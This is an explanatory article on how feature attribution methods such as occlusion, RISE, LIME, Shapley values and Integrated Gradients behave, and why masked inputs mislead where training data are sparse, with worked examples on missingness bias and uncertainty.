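# Feature attribution and uncertainty estimates for large models where training data are sparse

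## Attribution, uncertainty and sparse data: the basic ideas

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a word of a sentence, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Uncertainty estimation, a related field, assesses how far the output should be trusted. Both depend on what the model learned from its training data, and both become doubtful where those data were sparse. Attribution has a further difficulty because many of its methods remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, and a photograph with half its area blacked out resembles nothing in the training set.

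### Scores for one output

Attribution methods treat a model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a number, $f(x)$. A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a token (the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit), a sentence, or a column in a table. A classifier returns one number per class, so the user has to choose which one to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. The attribution for that output and input is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$, one for each feature.

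Suppose a classifier gives the class "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cow in a field. If the photograph is divided into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the attribution consists of 196 scores, one for each patch, which software usually draws as a heat map over the photograph. Large scores on the head and back suggest that the classifier responds to the animal, while large scores on the grass suggest that it has learned to associate green fields with cows, in which case it may well fail on a cow on a beach.

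*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction to the subject, gives the example of a film review that opens with "this sorry movie" and ends with the claim that the film stinks to heaven. A classifier correctly labels the review as negative, but changing "this" to "that" in the opening sentence flips the label to positive. Most people would expect "sorry" and "stinks" to get the high attribution scores, so a score near zero for "this" would look sensible even though it would miss the classifier's sensitivity to that word. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model actually uses, rather than what looks convincing to a person.

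The scores also depend on choices made before any computation starts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, points out that scores for pixels and scores for patches are not directly comparable, and that a large score describes the model and does not guarantee anything about causes in the world. These choices are harder for large language models. The output is a whole text, so there is no obvious single number to explain, and the same prompt can produce a different text on the next run. It is also unclear whether the natural unit of explanation is a token, a phrase or a document. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for such models as largely an open problem.

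### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy, however many tosses they have studied. Someone who knows no Swahili also has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

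A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, and it is also 50% for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, if we average over every possible bias. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) makes a similar point about classifiers, whose low confidence can mean either that the input is ambiguous or that the training data contained few inputs like it. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and training on more digits will not settle which it is.

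The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Two groups of patients may overlap completely on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is available, so that uncertainty which looked irreducible disappears. But adding features also raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn and needs more data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore calls the division a modelling convention and not a property of the data. The convention is still useful for identifying when collecting more examples is worth the money.

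A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One confident mistake is therefore little evidence of poor calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that an image classifier wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty, but even a perfectly calibrated model gets about one in six of its 83% answers wrong. Miscalibration can be detected only over many answers, and an average over all of them can hide it on rare inputs. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, of which 950 concern common inputs and 50 concern rare ones. If 880 of the common answers and 20 of the rare ones are right, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, with 900 right out of 1,000, but it is right on only 40% of the rare inputs.

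An input is out-of-distribution if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce it. A chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a model that learned from microscope images of blood cells. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for such inputs, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, but nothing in an ordinary classifier enforces this. The blood-cell model has to divide all its probability among types of blood cell, whatever image it receives, and it may put nearly all of it on one type. Inputs from within the distribution can also cause difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* stresses that some inputs belong to the distribution but are rare, like an unusual cell type with a handful of training images.

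### Why most of the input space is empty

Ten features with ten possible values each make 10 billion combinations. A million training examples cover at most one combination in 10,000.

The problem is far worse for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains at most $10^{14}$ of them, and a corpus a thousand times larger would contain at most $10^{17}$. Nearly all of the missing sequences are gibberish. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) argues that a model needs to work only on in-distribution inputs, since most of the remaining space is meaningless. This position is reasonable for prediction but harder to accept for attribution, because masking (removing features to see how the output changes) produces the kind of input it excludes.

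The argument has a geometric version for images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, ask when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of training examples. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a known theorem implies that a new point is likely to lie in the hull only if there are at least about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, when $d$ is large. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. An image in ImageNet, a standard collection with about a million training pictures, consists of 150,528 numbers, for which the formula gives a number more than 22,000 digits long.

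Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the last figure does not apply to them literally. Real images may lie on a thin, simple surface within the larger space, which could reduce the number of examples needed. Thinness alone does not guarantee this reduction. Balestriero and colleagues show that even data along a single curve can require exponentially many examples if the curve bends through enough dimensions.

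Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models which perform very well are extrapolating all the time, and that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He finds that most test inputs do lie within the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the network has converted the pixels into learned features. He also finds that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. Raw counts of empty combinations therefore overstate the danger to prediction. A sparse region here means a part of the input space with few or no training examples nearby, and how near is near enough depends on what the model has learned.

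### Rare inputs, strange masked copies, small training sets

Data can be sparse in three ways, and each threatens a different part of the explanation.

When the input itself is rare, the prediction $f(x)$ gets worse, and the attribution gets worse with it. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023) gives the example of a model for wildlife photographs whose explanations highlight tree branches on pictures from outside the training distribution. If the model really is relying on branches, the attribution method may be working correctly. But a faithful explanation does not correct a bad prediction, and it can make matters worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a prediction about which the model is highly uncertain may convey false confidence and lead people to rely on it.

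Alternatively, the input is ordinary and its masked copies are not. The cow in the field is a typical photograph and the prediction is sound. To score one patch by occlusion, the simplest masking method, software covers the patch and computes

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without feature } i).$$

The first term on the right is trustworthy. The second is the model's output for a picture with a black square in it. If the training set held no such pictures, that output is an extrapolation that may have little to do with the missing patch. The scores can therefore be wrong even when the prediction is fine, and checking only the prediction will not reveal the problem. A bigger training set of natural photographs would not obviously help, since those photographs would not show cows with black squares on them either. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*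 (2025) writes the restriction into its definition of the task, under which an attribution that relies on any out-of-distribution instance is invalid because it describes behaviour that is irrelevant to real data. Much common practice does not count as feature attribution under that definition.

Finally, the whole training set may be small, or the fine-tuning set, which is the additional data used to adapt a general model to a particular task. The function $f$ itself is then uncertain, because another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model and therefore different scores for the same input. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) divides the resulting error into two parts: the spread of the scores among models trained on different samples of equal size, and the difference between their average and the average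 for models trained on plenty of data. Neither part has to be large, and the spread can be modest for the features that matter most, but neither can be measured from a single trained model.

Medical datasets often have this problem even when they are large, because they can contain very few cases of the disease. The lung-cancer dataset in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,464 people, but only 1.855% of them had the disease, so a model has about 324 cases to learn from.

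### Three questions that sound alike

Wang and colleagues also describe a case that helps separate three questions people often confuse. A 71-year-old man smokes and drinks but has a good diet. The model wrongly predicts lung cancer, with an overall uncertainty score of 0.916.

Feature attribution is ordinarily used to identify which features drove a prediction. For the output "lung cancer", the result is a set of feature scores.

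An uncertainty attribution is another set of scores, showing how much each feature contributed to the uncertainty, and it need not resemble the attribution for the prediction. In this case "Smoker" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.916, "Sex" for 0.24 and "Alcohol" for 0.11. An oncologist who looked at the scores remarked that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes. More patients with the same yes-or-no column would not separate light smokers from heavy ones, but a more detailed column might, which again shows that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can move.

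Attribution uncertainty is uncertainty about the attribution itself. The 0.48 might have been 0.3 if the researchers had trained the model on other patients or run a partly random attribution method a second time. A confident, accurate prediction does not remove this uncertainty. For example, if a table records height in both centimetres and inches, the model may predict very well from either column, and the division of credit between them is close to arbitrary. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) concerns a related case, in which models with equivalent predictions give different attributions because they belong to different model families, even without a shortage of data.

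*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which uncertainty attribution and attribution uncertainty coincide. Suppose several versions of a model each make a prediction for the same input, and an attribution method scores the features for each version. The variation in a feature's score across versions can be read as uncertainty about the attribution. If the scores always add up to the prediction, the variance of the prediction is the sum of the variances of the scores, plus terms for how the scores vary together. The variance of one feature's score is then also that feature's own contribution to the model's uncertainty. The argument requires a method whose scores are linear in the prediction, and it fails for methods that rely on random sampling, because their scores vary even when the model does not.

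Outside those conditions, the questions need separate answers, although one answer can bear on another. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rejecting an explanation when the model's epistemic uncertainty about the prediction is high. With a good uncertainty estimate, that rule should catch many rare inputs and some of the damage from small training sets. It protects much less well when the photograph is ordinary and only its masked copies are strange, because the rule uses the model's uncertainty about the original photograph.

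## How occlusion and masking methods compute an attribution

Occlusion scores each patch from one masked copy of the input. Other masking methods cover many combinations of patches and need a rule for turning thousands of outputs into one score per patch. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 such methods and described each by three choices: how to remove features, which output to watch, and how to summarise the changes. The choices are independent, so a user can pair any way of removing features with any summary. Covert and colleagues built and tested more than 60 new methods by combining these choices, and concluded that the differences between published methods are often minor.

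### Removing features and choosing an output

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the software has to replace a patch rather than leave it out. The replacement can be black, grey, a blur of the original pixels or content from a generative model. For text, the software can delete a word or substitute another. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) uses a language model to find the substitutes. Some of these operations remove less information than they seem to. Covert and colleagues point out that a blurred region still depends on the original pixels, and that something as large as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

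Tables raise the same issue. In the earlier table with height in both centimetres and inches, the software might remove the centimetres column by replacing a person's value with one from another person chosen at random, which produces a person with two different heights. Drawing only from people with the same height in inches avoids this. The two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, so they can give different attributions for the same model.

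Once the user has chosen a replacement for removed features, the model has an output $v(S)$ for every possible set $S$ of remaining features. If $D$ is the set of all features, $v(D)$ is the ordinary prediction $f(x)$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when every feature is replaced. The formulas below use $v(S)$ without correcting for any distortion from the replacement values.

Instead of a class probability $p$, the user can track the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or the model's error. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both drops of 0.09 in probability, but in log-odds the first is a drop of 2.40 and the second a drop of 0.36. Switching from probability to log-odds does not change how occlusion ranks the patches of a single image, but it can change the ranking for methods that average over many masked copies.

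### One patch at a time

In this notation the occlusion formula becomes

$$\phi_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described the idea in 2008. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it on images by moving a grey square across a photograph and mapping the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". For a picture of a car, the result depended on which output they measured. The strongest feature map in a late layer responded to text on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

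The squares can overlap, which gives a finer map but requires more computation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, moved a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across images 224 pixels wide. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 model runs.

Occlusion takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it misses redundancy. If a cow's head and body are each enough for a model to identify it, covering either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero. Covert and colleagues warn that groups of correlated features can get scores near zero in this way even when the group matters a great deal.

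### Many patches at a time

Removing patches in combination is the obvious remedy. RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, does this at random. The software draws a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it. Areas near zero go dark. After $N$ such masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, the score of a pixel is the average output over the masked copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

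$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\bar m} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\, m_k(i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\bar m$ is the average mask value. With masks of pure zeros and ones, this estimates the mean of $v(S)$ over all random sets $S$ that contain feature $i$.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for the coarse grid. Masking every pixel independently would create too many possible masks to sample well, and small, scattered pixel changes can shift a model's confidence sharply. Even with this grid, they needed 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps still contained visible noise.

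One example in the RISE paper bears directly on sparse training data. A classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the scores for "cow" were concentrated on the one black sheep. The paper suggests that the training set may have contained few black sheep. The attribution cannot confirm this, but a developer can use it to decide which images to look for. RISE can also explain image captions by taking the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far, as the output. Words such as "horse" and "carriage" then each get their own map.

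LIME uses random masks too, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels, and grey out random selections of them. Each masked copy becomes a row of zeros and ones, $z$, in which $z_i = 1$ if region $i$ is still there. LIME then looks for the coefficients $b_0, \dots, b_d$ that minimise

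$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - b_0 - \sum_{i} b_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

subject to a limit on how many regions may have a nonzero coefficient. The coefficient $b_i$ is the score of region $i$. The weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies close to the original count for more, and the user chooses the width $\sigma$.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is strongly non-linear even close to the original input. They also note that the choice of features limits what can be explained. For example, the presence or absence of individual regions cannot explain a classifier that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the classifier responds to the tone of the whole picture.

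### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players who contributed to it together. In an attribution the players are features, the payoff is the output, and the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

To evaluate the formula, we can start with a blank image, reveal the patches one by one in some order, and credit each patch with the change in output when it appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

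For 196 patches there are far too many orders to try, so Shapley sampling uses a random selection:

1. Shuffle the patches into a random order.
2. Run the model on the blank image, then reveal the first patch and run it again.
3. Credit the first patch with the difference between the two outputs.
4. Continue until the whole image is visible.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each patch's credits.

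Within any one order, the credits add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ because the intermediate outputs cancel. The averages therefore have the correct total after even one order. The individual scores may still be far off at that point, so a correct total does not show that enough orders have been sampled.

Besides this total, Shapley values guarantee that two features with the same effect in every combination get the same score, and that a feature with no effect in any combination gets zero. For these reasons, Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of the summaries. These guarantees apply to how the method divides up $v(S)$, but they don't make $v(S)$ itself meaningful when the masked copies are strange.

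Covert and colleagues also show that LIME's linear fit reproduces several of the other methods if one removes the limit on coefficients and changes the weights. Giving weight only to the full image and the copies missing one feature produces the same attributions as occlusion. Another set of weights produces the exact Shapley values, and KernelSHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, is based on this result.

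### One model, several answers

A model might need only one of two patches to recognise an object. Its output is 0.9 when at least one patch is present and 0.1 when neither is.

Occlusion gives both patches a score of 0 because the output stays at 0.9 when either patch alone is removed. Shapley values average each patch's contribution over the two orders in which the patches can be added. The first patch added raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets 0.8, and the second gets 0. Each patch therefore averages 0.4, and the two scores add up to the total change of 0.8. RISE keeps each patch with probability one half and scores a patch by averaging the output over the copies in which it is visible. Those outputs are all 0.9, so both patches score 0.9.

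Each method computes a different quantity from the same four model outputs. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when only one patch is removed. The Shapley value averages the gain in output from revealing a patch at different stages of revealing the image. RISE averages outputs without subtracting any, so its scores are outputs rather than changes in output. If the image had a third, irrelevant patch, RISE would give it 0.7, the average output over all the masked copies. A RISE score therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same image.

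Now suppose that the model needs both patches, so that the output is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise.

| Method | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| RISE | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Two models that behave quite differently can have identical Shapley values but clearly different occlusion scores. None of these methods is clearly the correct one. Occlusion suits a user who wants to know whether the prediction would hold if a patch were removed, while dividing up the whole prediction requires something like Shapley values.

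The linear fit can also predict a probability above 1. When either patch is enough, the best linear model with equal weights has a constant of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.4 for each patch, so it predicts 1.1 for the full image. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original image, which reduces this error but also changes the scores. If a copy's weight halves with each missing patch, the coefficients fall from 0.4 to about 0.27, closer to the occlusion scores.

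### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over masks, one can look for a single informative one. Fong and Vedaldi's method of 2017, Meaningful Perturbations, looks for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, it chooses the set $S$ that minimises

$$v(D \setminus S) + \lambda |S|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each patch removed. Extremal perturbations, which Fong and others introduced in 2019, can instead fix the size of the region and look for the $k$ patches that best preserve the prediction on their own.

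In the example where either patch is enough, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the first method's objective is 0.9 when nothing is removed, 1.0 when one patch is removed and 0.3 when both are removed. The method minimizes this objective, so it marks both patches. Extremal perturbations with $k = 1$ would keep one patch, but the formula does not determine which. A user who saw only that mask might conclude that the other patch was irrelevant.

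There are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose 10 patches out of 196, so neither method can test them all. Instead, both let each mask value vary continuously between 0 and 1 and adjust the values step by step, using the gradient of the output. This requires access to the model's internals. It can also mislead, because the optimisation searches for the masked copies with the most extreme outputs, and where the model is extrapolating, an extreme output may be an artefact of the mask.

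Greedy selection computes an attribution without gradients. It starts from a blank image, tries each region on its own and keeps the one that gives the highest output. It then tries each remaining region together with those already kept, and repeats this until the image is complete. The order of selection is the attribution. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can miss the best small set of regions. If the model needs two patches together, each alone might give an output of 0.1, the same as an irrelevant patch, so the first choice is arbitrary. Dividing the image too finely makes this more likely, because it splits a recognisable part into pieces that mean little separately.

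An alternative method, TRACE, tests whole sets of regions. In each round, it samples many masks with exactly $k$ visible regions and keeps the best-scoring ones. Regions that occur often in those masks are then more likely to be visible in the next round. The number of model runs depends on the number of rounds and samples, which the user sets in advance, and not on the number of regions. TRACE returns the best mask it found, which is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

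Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using a benchmark for answers that describe objects missing from the image. Applying a single mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for Qwen and 96.00% for LLaVA. These results show that the masks can change a model's answer, but they are weaker evidence about what the model relied on in the intact image, because the corrected answers also come from altered images.

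### A path instead of a mask

Integrated Gradients does not remove features one set at a time. It starts from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and fades in the whole input $x$ along a straight line. At each point on the way, it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do, but they depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the model relies on the black sheep's wool. The dim images along the path may also be unlike the training data, so the method may still evaluate the model where data are sparse, even though it uses no masks.

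### What masking costs

The table shows the computation required for one image divided into 14 by 14 patches. The 100 orders, 300 steps and 50 steps are example settings.

| Method | Model runs | Missing from the altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 197 | one patch, or 0.5% of the image |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | half the image on average |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 | anything from very little to nearly everything |
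| Shapley values, exact | about $10^{59}$ | every possible combination |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 19,502 | from nothing to everything |
| Greedy selection | 19,306 | from all but one patch to nothing |
| Optimised mask, 300 steps | 300, plus 300 gradient computations | depends on the penalty or mask size |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50, plus 50 gradient computations | no patch, but the whole image is faded |

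The figures for RISE come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who also ran LIME with 1,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing test on a much simpler model. They reported in 2016 that LIME took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image classifier. Hardware has become faster since then, but models have also grown. If one run takes a tenth of a second, occlusion takes 20 seconds and 100 Shapley orders take more than half an hour. Running masked copies in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. Greedy selection benefits less because each choice depends on the one before it.

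Long prompts make these methods more expensive. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and each run of a large language model costs one cent. Scoring every token costs about $20 by occlusion, $2,000 with 100 Shapley orders and $20,000 by greedy selection. Scoring 100 sentences instead would reduce the cost of occlusion to about $1, but individual words would no longer have their own scores.

Sampling fewer masks reduces computation but makes the scores noisier. Halving the random error takes four times as many runs. When an attribution is unstable, it may be worth sampling more masks before drawing conclusions about the model.

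When patches are added in random order, each patch is equally likely to appear at any point, so about half of the comparisons behind its Shapley value involve images with more than half of their patches missing. Occlusion stays much closer to the original photograph, but it cannot detect that two patches are redundant. Detecting this requires removing both patches, and for larger redundant groups, most of the object. The methods that handle redundancy better therefore rely more heavily on the model's behaviour where training data are sparse.

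### Masks learned before classification

A different way to reduce the cost is to train a second network to produce the mask directly. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, go further and train the mask generator together with the classifier. The generator looks at the image and produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The classifier then receives

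$$M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \text{noise},$$

where the noise has the same average and spread as the pixels of that image. They chose noise over a plain cover because it shifts the image less far from the data the classifier knows.

Training minimises the sum of five terms. Two penalise wrong answers on masked and unmasked versions of the image, and a third penalises differences between the classifier's internal representations of the two. The fourth pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, with a target distribution whose average is 0.29, so the generator has to hide most of the image. The fifth keeps the mask smooth. After training, a single run of the generator produces the attribution. Formby and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks.

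The classifier in these experiments was ResNet-18, which is small by current standards. The method requires training the classifier in a particular way, so it cannot explain a large model that somebody else has already trained. The mask also identifies a region that is enough for the prediction but does not show which parts of that region matter most.

The generator computes the mask from the entire image, so the mask's outline could itself carry information about the class. A classifier could learn to recognise a cow partly from a cow-shaped hole in the noise. The loss terms that Formby and colleagues use do not obviously rule this out. Covert and colleagues raise a related objection to L2X, an earlier method that trains a feature selector together with a model that predicts from the selected features. They argue that predictions from partial inputs may not be faithful, because the choice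 of what to remove depends on the input.

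## Why masked inputs give misleading scores

Two models can give the same output on every realistic input and still get very different attributions. Suppose a table has two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal in every row and average zero. The earlier columns for height in centimetres and in inches form such a pair once an analyst has rescaled both to the same average and spread. Now take two models:

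$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The bracket in $g$ is zero for every training row, so no test on such rows can tell the models apart. To explain the output for the row (1, 1), we can replace masked inputs with their average, zero.

| Input | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original row | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), first column masked | 0 | −10 |
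| (1, 0), second column masked | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 0), both masked | 0 | 0 |

For $f$, occlusion gives scores of 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. For $g$, it gives 1 − (−10) = 11 and 1 − 11 = −10. The Shapley values match these scores because both models are linear. Both pairs add to 1, the correct total, so checking the total does not reveal a problem.

The factor of 10 is arbitrary. With any other number $c$ in its place, the scores are $1 + c$ and $-c$. The training data determine the sum of the two scores but not the individual scores, and adding a million more rows with equal columns would not change that.

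The division depends instead on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. In a linear model with two equal columns, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If the weights start equal, the final scores are 0.5 and 0.5. Reaching $g$ would require starting weights that differ by 21, which nobody would choose, so the example exaggerates the effect for a table this small. But a large network has millions of weights, and its training data leave many more such differences undetermined.

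Integrated Gradients also gives scores of 11 and −10 for $g$, even though its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through points where $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient for $x_1$ measures the effect of changing $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed, and any such change makes the two columns unequal, which they never are in the training data.

### Missingness bias and its measure

In the two-column example, the error could go in either direction, but in real classifiers, masking often pushes predictions towards the same few classes. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for this systematic distortion, which comes from the masking itself rather than from the loss of the removed information.

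Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class with and without masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked copies, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a model labels half of clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the masked copies "healthy". The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be zero if the label frequencies had stayed the same, and 0.69 if every masked copy had been labelled "healthy".

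Jain and colleagues instead report the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the model predicts all classes equally often. When the clean predictions are spread evenly over $m$ classes, the KL divergence is $\ln m$ minus the entropy on masked copies, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

The divergence uses only overall class frequencies. If masking changed every "healthy" prediction to "tumour" and vice versa, a 50/50 split would remain 50/50 and the divergence would be zero, although every prediction had changed. The divergence can also be high when the model is making the best guess available. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and the software blacks out whole images. The best guess is then "healthy" every time, which gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$. The divergence is therefore most informative when masking leaves enough of the image to identify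 the correct class.

### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. They compared two image classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a value for every pixel, so they removed patches by blacking them out. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a token and can run on any subset of tokens, so they left out the tokens for the removed patches.

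As the researchers blacked out more patches, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the model's new predictions mostly bore little relation to the original picture. For example, it classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Lost information is unlikely to fully explain these changes, because predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

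This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. This affected the transformer much less than ResNet-50, but more than leaving out the tokens did, so both factors matter. Using other colours did not solve the problem for ResNet-50. Blurring reduced the bias but also removed less information.

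The pattern of a mask can affect accuracy more than what the mask covers. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they blacked out more and more of each image. Averaged over all levels of masking, accuracy was 0.340 when they covered the most salient square patches first and 0.181 when they covered patches at random. They attribute this to the crossword effect, in which random patches make a grid of scattered squares, whereas salient patches tend to form one connected area. When they masked irregular segments instead of squares, covering the most salient first gave lower accuracy (0.124) than covering segments at random (0.395), as expected.

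Balasubramanian and Feizi also removed the same random patches by layer masking, their technique for keeping the covered area out of each layer's computation. Average accuracy rose from 0.181 with black squares to 0.577 with layer masking. The visible content and the model's weights were the same in both cases, so much of the lost accuracy was due to the black squares rather than the missing content.

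If every black patch lowered the output by the same amount, occlusion would still rank the patches correctly. The crossword effect is more harmful because it depends on which other patches are already black. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out the patches LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly as blacking out random ones. The damage from the mask was therefore large enough to hide any difference between LIME's ranking and a random one, but the result does not show whether LIME's scores were wrong, because the test uses black patches too.

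### Missing words

Text might seem safer because software can delete a word without leaving a hole. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by current standards. They fine-tuned each model with ten random seeds on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

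- deleting the token, which shifts the positions of the words after it
- substituting a placeholder that stands for a hidden word
- replacing the token's internal vector with zeros
- blocking attention to the token, so that the model cannot use it but the other words keep their positions
- averaging the output over substitutes from a language model

Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect the method of removal. Blocking attention and using the placeholder worked best. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the placeholder. For RoBERTa on the same task, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

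Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, but the comparison is uneven. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random maskings of each text for the other four methods, but used a single masking for this one to limit computation.

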